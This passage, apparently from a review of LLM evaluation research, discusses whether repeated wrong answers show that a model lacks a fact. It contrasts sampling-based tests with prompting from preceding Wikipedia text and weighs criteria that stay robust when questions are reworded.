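Repeated wrong answers are also imperfect evidence that a fact is missing. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* argues that a model that keeps answering wrongly usually lacks the fact, because in 91% to 98% of cases the right answer never appeared in eight attempts. But all eight used the same wording. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested whether models could supply a fact when given the Wikipedia text that leads up to it. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of 2,150 facts. Without reasoning, they still failed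 to recall 25% to 33% of the facts when asked ordinary questions. The preceding text may have helped them infer some answers, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that a model could guess.

*Inside-Out* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, yet scored it above every wrong answer. The model's parameters contain such a fact in some form, but a user who asks for it is very unlikely to get it.

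The right label depends on what the tester wants to find out. A tester deciding whether a chatbot should answer a question needs to know whether it can produce the fact when asked, so repeated correct answers are a sensible criterion if they stay correct when the question is reworded. Calderon and colleagues require a majority of right answers to each of four questions, two of which reverse the fact and ask for its subject. A model that can correctly answer which band first played at a certain club, but not where that band first played, would fail this test, although it should still answer the first question.
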